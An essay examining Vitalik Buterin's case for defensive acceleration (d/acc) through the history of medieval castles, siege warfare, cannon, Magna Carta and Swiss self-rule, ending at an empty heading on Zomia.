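# Castles, defense-dominant eras and Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

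## What did Buterin argue, and where do castles come in?

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the view that people should speed up the development of technologies that protect them, and should favor the ones that work without concentrating power in a few hands. Vitalik Buterin named it in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record kept by many computers so that no single company controls it. The essay applies the same preference for spreading control to medicine, computer security, public debate and AI. Buterin also argued from history that free and democratic government does better where attack is difficult than where it is easy.

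### The quarrel over technology in late 2023

Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" a month earlier. Andreessen wanted people to regain their enthusiasm for technology and build it through markets, and he rejected what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. A growing movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, similarly argued that technological progress brings enormous benefits and so should go as fast as possible. Their opponents feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, could escape human control or even kill everyone.

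Then, in November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and the attempt failed. Buterin was more interested in how the board had made its decision than in whether OpenAI was moving too fast, which was the subject of much of the public argument. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board above a profit-seeking business as a check on reckless moves, but in practice, he wrote, a handful of unaccountable people had acted on secret information and declined to explain themselves. He saw the same flaw in many other plans to save the world, which give a small group great and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

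On most technology, Buterin sides with the accelerationists. He cites a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the two world wars were dips in a much larger rise, and he thinks a decade of delay would do great harm. But he denies that progress turns out well without deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them for decades. He concludes that people can and should choose which technologies come first.

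Buterin thinks the choice matters most for AI, because he considers it a new type of mind and doubts that earlier inventions are much of a guide to it. He fears both human extinction and a government with enough surveillance and automation to hold power forever. Many ways of preventing extinction make such a government more likely. He offered d/acc as a way to reduce both risks. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential.

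### What it means for the world to favor defense

The essay is based on an idea from the study of war, the offense–defense balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Suppose a town spends $10 million on its defenses. If an enemy must spend $30 million to take the town, the ratio is 3, and defense has a clear advantage. If $5 million is enough, the ratio is 0.5 and the advantage lies with the attacker. Now let both sides put the same share of their wealth into the fight. At a ratio of 3, the town can hold out against any enemy less than three times as rich as itself. At 0.5, it can fall to an enemy only half as rich. A high ratio is thus what lets small communities survive next to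 large ones, although only up to a point: an empire ten times as rich as the town still wins when the ratio is 3. (The example treats the ratio as fixed. In practice it may shift as both sides spend more.)

Buterin uses the idea much more loosely than Glaser and Kaufmann do. His definition of an attack covers anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel the need to react to, so it includes viruses, hackers and online fraud as well as armies. He speaks of "defense-favoring" worlds, while scholars more often call a period or field defense-dominant.

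### Three claims

His argument from there contains three claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

Buterin's most straightforward argument is that a defense-favoring world is safer. Fewer people die, less wealth is destroyed and less time goes into conflict. International relations theorists would add a reason that Buterin leaves out. When a state arms itself, its neighbors often feel threatened and arm in turn. Where defense has the advantage, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without prompting its neighbors to arm.

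He also claims that a defense-favoring world helps free and democratic government, a benefit he considers less appreciated. Part of his reasoning is that a loosely governed society cannot last if any strong neighbor can overrun it. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin wrote that where defense is hard, he expects either a period of war of all against all that eventually leads to rule by the strongest, or a protector who steps forward and stays in power permanently.

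The rest of Buterin's reasoning is about coercion at home, and it comes from an experiment in his own field. He had advised a program that funded Ethereum projects according to how many people contributed to each. After a small scandal over payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed that participants also be able to pay to take money away from a project, and people hated the idea. He concluded that groups are far better at rewarding together than at punishing together, and that this is why even quite democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. Good defenses make some decisions about punishment unnecessary. The authorities have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker if computers are secure, and less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

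The remaining claim is that technology can do what terrain has done. In the 2023 essay, Buterin mostly takes this for granted as he moves from the Swiss Alps to vaccines and encryption. He put it more openly in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization with a podcast on global problems. He said the aim is to change the landscape itself, so that the world comes to resemble "mountains and rivers" more than open steppe. The whole program depends on this claim, because engineers can learn nothing from Switzerland if only geography can produce the political benefits.

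### What he takes from history

Buterin's historical cases take up only a few paragraphs of the essay, and he presents them as illustrations.

Buterin's first example is Switzerland. He calls it perhaps the closest thing in the real world to a classical-liberal utopia, because its cantons (provinces) hold a great deal of power, referendums settle major questions, and many residents do not know who the president is. He argues that the country has survived severe outside pressure partly through excellent political strategy and partly because of its mountains. In the interview, he added that the mountains protected Switzerland during the Second World War, when Nazi-held territory surrounded it for about four years.

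His next example is Zomia, a name for the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples the political scientist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Buterin calls these societies anarchist and infers that they, too, kept their freedom and independence largely because of mountainous terrain. He contrasts them with the Eurasian steppes, which his essay says only are the exact opposite of a governance utopia. He told 80,000 Hours that the whole mindset on open grassland is to conquer or be conquered, which he regards as a breeding ground for the forms of government people now find dystopian.

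Buterin takes the distinction between maritime and continental powers from the historian Sarah Paine. Water protects maritime powers as mountains protect Switzerland. On his account of her theory, an island power such as Britain is more likely to value freedom and democracy, welcome foreigners and take an interest in trade. Voluntary trade is easy and involuntary invasion difficult in both Switzerland and the island states, and Buterin writes that this combination seems ideal for human flourishing.

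These cases all concern protection against outsiders. Buterin relies on present-day examples, like vaccines and computer security, to argue that good defenses reduce coercion at home.

### Four fields of defense

To turn the principle into a program, Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits the world of atoms by size and the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

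In large-scale physical defense, which covers what most people mean by "defense", Buterin considers infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster the most underrated technology. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online after Russia's 2022 invasion. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so tools that let people live without those chains would save many lives and be of little use to an aggressor. He is less enthusiastic about weapons, because he thinks seeing military technology as a force for good requires believing that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, in this war and in later ones.

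Biological defense works at the small scale, and Buterin's most fully explained example is cleaner indoor air. In the interview, he imagined a room where filtering removes the average harmful particle in about a minute instead of an hour. He suggested that using such filtering widely might halve the number of people each patient infects, without requiring anyone to obey an order.

In cyber defense it is easy to say who the attacker is, because the person breaking into someone else's account is in the wrong. Buterin works in this field, and he particularly emphasizes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A person could use one to show that she is a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is. A website could then keep out large numbers of fake users without collecting anyone's identity.

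Information defense deals with fraud and falsehood, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin's favorite tool is Community Notes, which lets users of Twitter (now X) attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm gives prominence to notes approved by users who usually disagree with each other, so no central authority has to decide what is true. He concedes that some related tools, which help communities find points of agreement, are hardly defense at all, and that a critic could fairly accuse him of forcing them into the category.

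### An older idea, and a problem of sorting

Buterin acknowledges that much of this has a precedent. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had already argued for differential technology development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis changes the program a good deal. Someone who cared only about the order of inventions could accept a world authority that enforced the right order. In his follow-up essay, Buterin treats that as one way to get d/acc wrong, because the central authority may itself be the source of the danger.

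Both the older idea and the newer one require somebody to decide which technologies are protective. Buterin admits that some are hard to classify. He counts nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral, and he notes that a technology may play different roles over different stretches of time. He replies that the concept of freedom also has unclear boundaries, but people still find it a useful principle.

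The scientist Michael Nielsen published *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) two days after the essay. He admires it but thinks defensive technology is hard to tell from offensive technology even outside borderline cases. Countries with nuclear weapons, for example, have often described them as defensive. Calling a technology offensive whenever one group can use it to kill another doesn't help, because a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen finds it clearer, though still tricky, to ask whose interests a technology serves. He also asks who will pay for safety. Markets tend to supply too little of it because it benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, and Buterin does not say in the essay how markets should change.

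Nielsen's question about interests is the harder one for Buterin's history, because a defense can work as its builders intended and still benefit some people at the expense of others.

### Where castles come in

Castles appear in the 2023 essay only in drawings near the top. The drawings show a road leading toward a bright castle or a dark one, stock images of a good and a bad future.

Buterin brought up castles in the 2024 interview, after the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai had argued that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single discovery that strongly favors attackers could be enough for catastrophe. Buterin answered that strong defenses in one area can make up for weak ones in another, as has happened many times before, and gave cannons and castles as his example. In the transcript, castles put an end to cannons,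 which is surely backwards. His point was that cannons made castles useless, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago.

By January 2025, Buterin had come to treat castles as something to avoid. In his follow-up essay he calls for defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." He does not elaborate, but the remark implies that a society can have many strong defenses and still be one no democrat would want to live in. The claim that easy defense helps free government then needs a further condition about the kind of defense and who holds it.

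Castles make a better test of d/acc than most of Buterin's own examples. A castle cost money, stood where its builder wanted it, and had a gate that somebody controlled. Vaccine factories, AI models and most of what an engineer could build in the name of defense are similar in these respects. Nobody built the Alps or decided who should live behind them, and they shelter rich and poor alike and slow down tax collectors as well as armies. Castles could also become obsolete, as Buterin's remark about cannons assumes, whereas a mountain range keeps most of its defensive value over the centuries.

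Buterin's program offers a partial answer to the problem of the gate. He wants defenses that people can use without relying on "large centralized actors." Balvi, a fund for research on airborne disease that grew out of his cryptocurrency windfall, requires every project it supports to be open source, with designs free for anyone to use. Few medieval villagers could have built their own castle, but any village with the right equipment could make a vaccine from a published recipe.

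## Did castles make defense dominant in medieval Europe?

Castles mostly did make defense dominant in sieges. From about 1000 until the early fifteenth century, an army in western Europe usually had to commit far more men and money to take a well-defended castle than the lord inside needed to hold it. But town walls may have contributed more to the defensive advantage than castles did, and that advantage did little for people who lived outside castle or town walls.

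### How a castle raised the cost of attack

A castle was a lord's fortified house, and usually also a military base and local government office. The historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections*, his blog series on fortification, that sensible builders aimed to make an attack require more resources than a likely enemy had or would think worth committing. They did not try to make a castle impregnable.

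Even a crude castle forced attackers to bring more men. An early "motte and bailey" castle was a wooden tower on a mound, with a fenced yard below and a ditch around it. Men with iron axes could cut through the fence in an afternoon, but that was slow enough to rule out a surprise raid. The attackers also had to split into groups to cut the fence, shoot at the defenders, and block the exits in case the garrison rushed out. Each group had to be strong enough to beat the garrison by itself, so an attack that had once needed roughly equal numbers now needed several times as many men.

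Marching past a castle was risky because its horsemen could cut an army's supply line or attack the foraging parties it relied on for food. An invader who wanted to keep the land and collect its revenue had to take the castle anyway, because the lord governed the district from it.

Time also favored the defender. In *Castles, Battles, and Bombs*, an economic study of military history, Brauer and van Tuyll write that besiegers often suffered more than the besieged from disease, hunger and lack of shelter, and had to watch for a relief army behind them. Custom limited how long feudal troops had to serve, and after that the ruler had to pay them. The garrison could be tiny. In 1216, thirteen defenders held up a substantial French army at one castle for fifteen days. Caernarfon, in Wales, survived two sieges in 1403–04 with only 28 men, who inflicted 300 casualties.

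### The attacker's options

Storming was the quickest method and the most dangerous. Devereaux thinks the greatest threat to most castles was attackers climbing over the wall from ladders or wooden towers. Brauer and van Tuyll report estimates that storming required between four and ten attackers per defender, and some castles held out against odds of fifty to one. Troops were often so reluctant to attack that nobles had to lead them. In 1088 a king leading an attack on a gate died when a woman threw a millstone onto his head.

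Miners could instead dig under a wall and bring it down. Builders responded with round towers, which were harder to undermine than square ones. Catapults were less of a threat than they appear in films. Even the big trebuchets of the fourteenth century mostly smashed battlements and gatehouses, and breaching a wall with one took enormous time and effort, if it worked at all.

The remaining ways to take a castle were starvation, bribery and negotiation. Every garrison would eventually run out of food, but a small one used up its stores slowly. The First Crusade took the walled city of Antioch in 1098, after a nine-month siege, when one of the crusade's leaders bribed a guard to let a group of men in.

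Most successful sieges ended in negotiation. William the Conqueror supposedly never failed to take a castle, but he took them mainly by agreement, and he once offered terms after three years outside a castle in Normandy. Liddiard (2010), in *Medieval Castles*, a guide for university teachers, notes that the politics around a siege usually mattered more than the soldiers and machines. A garrison whose lord was not coming to help had good reason to bargain. Surrenders are therefore weak evidence that castles were easy to take, because attackers often offered good terms to avoid a ruinous assault. Even a siege that ended in negotiation could be very expensive. The one that won Henry III Kenilworth in 1266 consumed the income of ten English counties.

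### The case for defense dominance

Historians have held for more than a century that medieval war favored the defender. Hans Delbrück, who wrote a standard history of warfare, saw "the exploitation of the defensive in fortified places" throughout the Middle Ages. Bachrach (1994), in *Medieval siege warfare*, quotes him and adds that Delbrück's English contemporary Charles Oman took much the same position. Bachrach considers Delbrück's volumes on the period worthless as a guide to it, but he agrees that sieges dominated European war from the fall of Rome until good guns appeared. He complains that earlier historians admitted this and then wrote about knights and battles instead.

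Frequent sieges don't prove that defense was dominant, because commanders might also besiege often if sieges were cheap and usually worked. Brauer and van Tuyll give evidence that sieges were expensive and didn't usually work. King Stephen of England spent £10,000 besieging Exeter Castle in the twelfth century, by their estimate five times his annual income. At the end of that century, an up-to-date castle cost about £1,000 to build, and a basic stone one could cost as little as £350. Stephen kept taking rebel castles one at a time, but rebels still held much of his kingdom when he died.

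No one has a full count of sieges won and lost, but Brauer and van Tuyll say it is undisputed that a very high proportion failed. They cite a study of some 150 motte and bailey castles in Belgium that found only five definite cases of capture. Records are scarce, and many of these castles may never have faced a serious attack, so the study doesn't show how often sieges succeeded.

Bachrach's main objection is that castle warfare was a rather minor part of siege operations. He argues that the major campaigns were fought over walled towns, many of them Roman in origin. When Count Geoffrey of Anjou conquered Normandy in the twelfth century, his capture of Caen and Rouen was decisive. Towns also had far more defenders than their small garrisons, because much of the male population could fight. Bachrach still thinks that before the First Crusade, attackers needed at least four men for each defender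 to storm a town. If he is right, medieval Europe was defense-dominant in sieges, but a good part of the advantage belonged to townspeople behind a shared wall.

### Château Gaillard

The cost of Château Gaillard shows how hard it is to quantify the defender's advantage. Richard I of England, who also ruled Normandy, built the castle in the 1190s to protect the duchy from the French king. According to Brauer and van Tuyll, the work took only two years and cost £11,500, which was 29 percent of Richard's revenue of about £39,500 for those years. He spent £7,000 on all his other castles combined.

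The French besieged Gaillard in 1203 and took it in 1204, which Brauer and van Tuyll put at five years after its completion. The siege lasted six months, and there was a five-week assault. Attackers got in through a window the defenders had left unguarded. Nobody had seriously tried to relieve the castle, and the remaining 140 men surrendered.

Calculating Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio also requires the attacker's costs. Brauer and van Tuyll give no figure for what the siege cost the French, but archers' wages allow a rough comparison with what Richard spent. Figures in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* (Rogers, 1993) imply that a foot archer earned a little over £3 a year in the mid-thirteenth century. At that wage, £11,500 would have paid more than 7,000 archers for six months. Knights, engineers and siege engines cost more, so a smaller army could have cost the same amount.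 Still, a siege would have had to be large to cost as much as the castle.

The comparison changes if we leave out the cost of the walls, which had already been paid by 1203. If the French brought ten men for every defender and each soldier cost the same, they would have spent ten times as much per day as the garrison. A castle could therefore seem a bargain to the lord inside it even when building it had been a burden on the treasury. The building cost also looks smaller when spread over a castle's long life. Gaillard held out for six months in another siege in the early fifteenth century, until the ropes for drawing water wore out, and the English had to starve it out again in 1429.

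No version of the ratio accounts for lapses such as an unguarded window, or for how much the attacker wanted the castle. Brauer and van Tuyll argue that a strong castle could deter an attack unless its location was truly vital, in which case the enemy would find a way to take it. A castle also needed an army that could come to its rescue, and money spent on walls could not pay for one. Only a few kings could afford both a network of castles and a field army.

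### What the walls left exposed

Castles did much less for the people around them. An enemy who could not take the castle could burn the villages, and Brauer and van Tuyll describe feuds that consisted largely of plundering civilians. The lord's castle was safe from such raids and gave him somewhere to keep his own loot. Strong walls also made wars longer, which meant more taxes and more raids. Devereaux is less gloomy about the raids, because he thinks peasants were good at surviving them and lasting damage took sustained effort. Either way, the safety that Buterin expects from strong defenses went mainly to people who could shelter inside the walls.

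Castles also couldn't move, and the Welsh often bypassed Edward I's castles, attacking them only when it suited them. Edward never spent more than ten days besieging a Welsh castle. He was one of the richest rulers of his age and the Welsh princes were much poorer, so even a ratio that favored the defender may not have been enough to save their castles.

Historians also disagree about how far castles were built for defense. Liddiard reports that specialists increasingly see them as noble residences in a military style. Much of the argument has been about Bodiam, in Sussex, whose owner obtained a royal license in 1385 to fortify his manor house for the defense of the surrounding country. It has a moat, battlements and gunports, but the moat is shallow and easy to drain, the gunports are impractical and higher ground overlooks the site. Revisionists conclude that the owner wanted a house that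 looked like a fortress, set in an ornamental lake. In 2007 the historian Colin Platt defended the military interpretation of castles in general, and HistoryNet, a popular history site, calls it "grossly misleading" to deny that they had military uses.

The revisionists have a strong case that Bodiam was built more for show than for defense, which makes the number of castles in a region a poor measure of how well defended it was. Their case weakens the evidence from sieges much less. Stephen spent £10,000 besieging Exeter because the castle was hard to take.

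### Cannon and the artillery fortress

Europeans used guns for about a century before guns did much damage to walls. When the English besieged Berwick in 1333, their cannon knocked down houses and churches inside the town, and the defenders surrendered only when food ran out. Henry V had larger guns in France in the 1410s, but Rouen still held out for nearly six months and Cherbourg for seven.

Rogers dates the change to the 1420s and 1430s and traces it to several improvements that worked together. Around 1400, the barrel of a large gun was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide. By 1430 it was at least three times as long, so the expanding gas pushed the ball for longer and it left the gun faster. Because a ball's energy rises with the square of its speed, a ball moving 1.5 times as fast hits with 2.25 times the energy. Gunners also stopped sealing each shot with wet mud and waiting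 for it to dry. Under the old procedure, a gunner who fired three shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome, because people thought he must be in league with the devil. Gunpowder formed into grains burned more quickly than loose powder, and better smelting helped cut the price of cannon by about a third.

This made sieges much shorter. Harfleur, in Normandy, resisted the English for more than three months in 1440 but made terms with the French in 1449 after a seventeen-day bombardment. At Blaye in 1451, long stretches of the town wall came down in five days. A contemporary English document listed Château Gaillard among a hundred strongholds lost to the French in 1450. The English had weaker artillery than the French, which explains some of the contrast. Local sympathy for the French does not explain their speed, because they also advanced quickly through Guyenne in the southwest, where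 people strongly favored the English.

Guns had moved the general advantage to the attacker, particularly the rich attacker. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and other traditional equipment. Some old fortifications could still resist, however. Brauer and van Tuyll mention that seven seventeenth-century cannon failed to reduce the twelfth-century keep at Rochester.

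Engineers in Italy countered cannons by building low, thick walls that cannonballs damaged less, and by adding angled bastions from which defenders could fire along the neighboring stretches of wall. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, dates fortresses that could withstand the new guns to the 1520s. He made these artillery fortresses central to his account of how Europe's way of war changed. He also popularized the name *trace italienne* for them, but now wants historians to drop it because neither he nor a Belgian scholar who looked into it could find anyone using it in the period.

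The new fortresses again made attack slow and expensive. A Dutch army captured 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629, but the siege required 25,000 men and a ring of siege works 40 kilometers long, according to figures in *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Europe?*, a set of university lecture notes that mistakenly calls the besiegers Spanish. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* describes how wars more often became strings of long sieges that lasted for years without a clear result.

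Defense had become strong again, but it was expensive. Brauer and van Tuyll write that only the wealthiest states and cities could afford the cannon and labor that such fortresses required. Potter (2023) likewise finds that new weapons made it far more expensive for France to defend its frontiers in the early sixteenth century. A minor lord could no longer spend a few hundred pounds on a fortification that would give a king trouble.

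### Dating the eras, and explaining them

Rogers's and Parker's accounts together indicate that defenders had the advantage in sieges until about 1430, attackers had it for roughly the next ninety years, and defenders then recovered it. The political scientist Jack Levy, in his 1984 review *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, found that earlier scholars largely agreed on a similar pattern, with defense superior from about 1200 to 1450 and offense from about 1450 to 1525, though they agreed less about some later periods. He also found that they used the idea of a balance in many senses, including ease of conquest, mobility and the incentive to strike first, and concluded that it was too vague to be much use in theory.

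Some disagreements about dates come from this vagueness. Many historians of early modern war begin with the French invasion of Italy in 1494, when new siege guns astonished the Italians, while Rogers begins with sieges in France two generations earlier. The balance could also differ between sieges and open battle. Rogers points out that charging cavalry usually decided battles in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when walls were at their most formidable. "Defense-dominant" is a reasonable description of medieval sieges but a poor one of medieval war as a whole.

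Political scientists have objected more broadly that technology seldom determines the balance between offense and defense by itself. Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), argues that the same technical change can have opposite effects depending on how armies use their forces. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examines railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He accepts that technology occasionally favors offense or defense, but finds that beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether wars break out. Both write about modern war, so their findings may not apply to the Middle Ages.

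Rogers gives a reason to think technology did matter greatly in the fifteenth century. Contemporaries credited the French victories of 1450 partly to clever trenches and covered gun positions, but besiegers had used much the same methods at Harfleur in 1415, when they could not yet break strong walls quickly. Between 1415 and 1450, the guns had improved more than anything else.

Biddle's kind of explanation works better for the castle's earlier success. Devereaux says that a Roman army was nearly certain to take almost any fortress if it had a few months, because it had the labor and organization to build huge earthworks. Most medieval armies lacked that labor and organization. Castles became prominent in the ninth century, as Charlemagne's empire broke up and local lords fortified their homes, and the rulers who might have attacked these castles were usually short of men and money as well.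 Weak central government therefore helped make castles hard to take. This complicates Buterin's argument, in which strong defenses come first and cause power to disperse.

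## Did strong defenses make people freer?

Castles made some people freer, mainly the barons who owned them. A castle let its lord bargain with his king, and that bargaining probably helped produce early legal limits on royal power. But a castle also let its lord, or a foreign conqueror, rule villagers who had no wall of their own. In Buterin's examples of Switzerland, Zomia and the island powers, defenses also protected some people and left others without protection from their rulers.

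### Two readings of the private castle

Political scientists often define a state by its monopoly of force. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly describes national states as organizations whose officials claim, more or less successfully, to control the main means of violence in a territory. By that definition, a state is incomplete where a lord holds his own castle.

Cappelen and Hariri (2022), in *Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State*, recorded who owned castles across medieval and early modern Europe and calculated the crown's share. A rising share would mean that the ruler was gaining a monopoly of force. The measure matches historians' accounts of how states formed in Denmark, Sweden and England. The project's University of Copenhagen web page, *Castles*, calls the modern state a necessary condition for democracy. If that is right, private castles hindered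 free government, however well they protected their owners.

*Castles* (Desierto and Koyama 2026) uses the same data to argue the opposite. Between 1088 and 1500, the crown held roughly 24 percent of castles in England and 8 percent in France, and never more than 39 percent in Castile. None of the three shows a trend toward royal control. Even strong kings didn't try to abolish private castles. Philip Augustus, who took Normandy from the English in 1204, gave many of its castles to his own vassals. But he kept the right to demand them back, and French lords generally had to open their castles to their overlord in an emergency, so these castles were never private in the modern sense.

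The two readings partly cover different centuries. Cappelen and Hariri's data continue to 1700, and the French crown began demolishing private strongholds in earnest only after 1629. By then the crown's share of castles was also a poor measure of its power. Cannon had made castles hardly worth repairing, so when English officials listed 60 royal castles in 1609, they described nearly all of them as ruinous.

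A stronger state also does not necessarily make people freer right away. Cappelen and Hariri find in *Taking out the church, bringing in the state* that the crown's gains around the Protestant Reformation made rulers independent of society in the short run. Even if democracy requires a state with a monopoly of force, establishing one may leave people less able to resist their king for several generations.

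### How a castle could make a king keep his word

Desierto and Koyama start with a medieval king who needs his barons' soldiers and revenue and promises each baron a share of the realm in return. Once a baron has pledged his resources, the king is tempted to take the share back, and no court can stop him.

A king loses more by cheating a baron who has a castle. Desierto and Koyama use James C. Scott's term "legibility" for how easily a ruler can see, count and tax what people have. A baron's wealth is less legible behind his own walls, and harder to seize. If the king cheats him, the baron can rebel and take back whatever his castle protects, while the king keeps the rest.

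As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pledged resources of a realm are worth 100, of which the king gets 50 percent and one baron gets 10 percent. If the king takes the baron's share, he gets 60 percent of whatever is left after the baron rebels. A weak castle might protect resources worth 5, leaving the king with 60 percent of 95, or 57, which is more than the 50 he would get by keeping his promise. A strong castle might protect resources worth 20, leaving him with 60 percent of 80, or 48, so he does better to keep his promise.

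In the full model, the king approaches the barons one at a time, and each joins or fights. A rebellion also weakens the king against the next baron, because he can't use the rebels' castles. Desierto and Koyama conclude that if the barons' castles are valuable enough, every baron joins, the king keeps all his promises and nobody rebels. With few castles, the realm is smaller and has more rebellions.

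The part about kings keeping promises follows easily from the setup. The part about barons joining is less secure, because its proof relies on the claim that when rebels withdraw more valuable castles, the next baron becomes less likely to defeat the king. The model's definitions imply that he becomes more likely to, since the king has lost those castles. The proof therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true because a baron who trusts the king's promise has more reason to accept it.

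The argument also assumes that kings have no other way to bind themselves, such as independent courts, that castles are hard to take, and that kings rely on their lords for soldiers. Desierto and Koyama think the model fits best between 900 and 1300, before more centralized states arose, although castles stayed important until the middle of the fifteenth century. In the model, barons deal only with the king, so neighboring lords never fight each other. The model includes no one besides the king and the barons, and peasants count, at most, as part of the wealth that a castle protects.

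### Magna Carta, cannon and the French Protestants

The model's best evidence comes from 1215, when rebel barons made King John of England accept Magna Carta, a charter limiting royal power. Desierto, Hall and Koyama argue in *Magna Carta* that such a bargain was more likely when barons could move large resources out of the king's reach. Using data on all the English barons of the time, they found that a baron was more likely to rebel if the rebels in his family network owned many castles. Families with many castles probably had other advantages too, so the castles may not explain the whole effect. Still, private castles seem to have contributed to one of the founding documents of constitutional government. But the charter's most famous promises were to "free men", and much of the English peasantry was legally unfree and subject to the same barons' courts.

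Norman England is a less convincing example. Desierto and Koyama note that it had 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones by 1154, and they think the baronial castles helped its rulers hold a large kingdom together. But King Stephen, who died that year, had spent most of his reign besieging rebels.

The arrival of effective cannon is a better test, because it made castles less valuable within a few decades. The model predicts more rebellion after such a change, and England then had the Wars of the Roses, a series of civil wars between 1455 and 1487. Castles mattered much less in these wars than in the barons' war of 1215–17. Desierto and Koyama count 20 pitched battles among 54 engagements in the Wars of the Roses, compared with 3 among 60 in the barons' war. But England also had a weak king and had just lost a long war in France, so cannon were at most one cause of the rebellions.

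English nobles owned siege guns, and rival factions repeatedly seized the throne. In France, the crown kept most of the artillery. French nobles rebelled too, but in 1465 the royal army took the castle of Gannat in a single day, and the monarchy went on to build a powerful tax state. Buterin expects a war of all against all where defense is hard, and eventually rule by the strongest. Late fifteenth-century England looks much like the first stage and France like the second, though France got there without England's long disorder. The two cases are some of the best historical support for his view.

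Town walls also protected French Protestants, an unpopular minority, in a way that a royal promise alone did not. The Edict of Nantes in 1598 gave them the right to worship in many places, and the crown also let them keep garrisons in a number of fortified towns. In 1629, after defeating them in war, the crown took away the garrisons but left the right to worship. Louis XIV revoked that right too in 1685, when they had no strongholds from which to resist him.

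### The people outside the wall

A baron who could defend himself against the king could also make war on his neighbors. Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, July 12, 2024*, describes Hugh of Lusignan, an eleventh-century lord in western France who was always fighting someone, sometimes several people at once. A peasant living outside the disputed castle at Mouzeuil would have had at least four changes of ruler in about two decades, and soldiers probably raided his fields each time. For that peasant, the local lord was the government, so limits on the king's power did little for him.

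The historian Thomas Bisson has written most fully about how such lords treated the people they ruled. In *The Crisis of the Twelfth Century* (2009), he portrays castle lordship as personal, often violent power with little accountability. His earlier *Tormented Voices* (1998) is about villagers in Catalonia who complained to their count that his local agents beat them and stole their goods. They wanted the distant count to protect them from these agents. Buterin admits in his 2023 essay that a faraway ruler's absence can leave room for "local hegemons to steal and oppress."

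Some historians think Bisson's account of the period is too dark. Dominique Barthélemy has argued that much of the apparent surge in violence around the year 1000 reflects a change in how people wrote documents. Desierto and Koyama add that most chroniclers were clergy who favored kings over nobles. These are good reasons to doubt that lords suddenly became more brutal. Even if they didn't, a castle that might shelter a peasant from another lord's raid was no use to him against its owner.

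A more centralized defense could shelter more people. In the late ninth century, King Alfred of Wessex built a network of fortified places called burhs, where people could take refuge from Viking raids. The king controlled them, so they would not count as decentralized, though a baron's castle might.

### Castles in the hands of conquerors

Castles also helped invaders keep what they had taken. Orderic Vitalis, a chronicler born nine years after the Norman conquest of England, thought the English had resisted weakly partly because they had so few castles, which supports Buterin. But the Normans then built castles all over the country. Domesday Book, the survey William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, records 166 houses in Lincoln that had been cleared for one. According to the Society of Indexers' *Castles in Great Britain and Ireland* (2026), kings used castles to control important towns and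 forests, and Norman lords used them to control their scattered estates. King David I of Scotland invited Anglo-Norman lords to help him colonize areas such as Galloway, and they built castles, as did the Norman invaders of Ireland in the 1170s.

Strong defenses can help an invader keep the land he has conquered. Edward I completed his conquest of Wales in 1283 and founded English towns beside several of his new castles. Later ordinances barred the Welsh from holding property in those towns. In 1403–04, 28 men held Caernarfon for the English crown through two sieges by forces made up mostly of Welsh rebels. In an offense–defense ratio, the garrison would count as the defender, although it was there to hold down a conquered country.

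### Switzerland

The Alps helped the Swiss govern themselves, but Savoy was just as mountainous and was ruled by a duke. Several Swiss valleys also formed alliances from the late thirteenth century, and Swiss militias of commoners fighting on foot defeated Habsburg armies at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386. Mountain passes made this easier, but the militias could not have won without villages and towns that could organize an army and trusted each other enough to send it.

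Swiss freedom also excluded many of the people the cantons ruled. The confederates conquered Aargau in 1415 and Thurgau in 1460, and governed much of both through bailiffs, officials who answered to the conquering cantons. Bern took Vaud in 1536, and other cantons ruled the Italian-speaking valleys of Ticino. The inhabitants remained subjects until 1798, when a French army invaded and the old confederation collapsed. The French plundered the country, but the subjects gained equal standing because Swiss defenses had failed, and all four territories became full cantons in 1803.

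Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the mountains protected Switzerland from the Nazis. From 1940, Switzerland planned to respond to a German attack by pulling most of its army back into the Alps and giving up much of the lowlands, where most of the population lived. The mountains made conquest harder and may well have helped deter it. If deterrence had failed, they would have done little to protect most Swiss families, much as a castle did little to protect the villages around it.

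### Zomia

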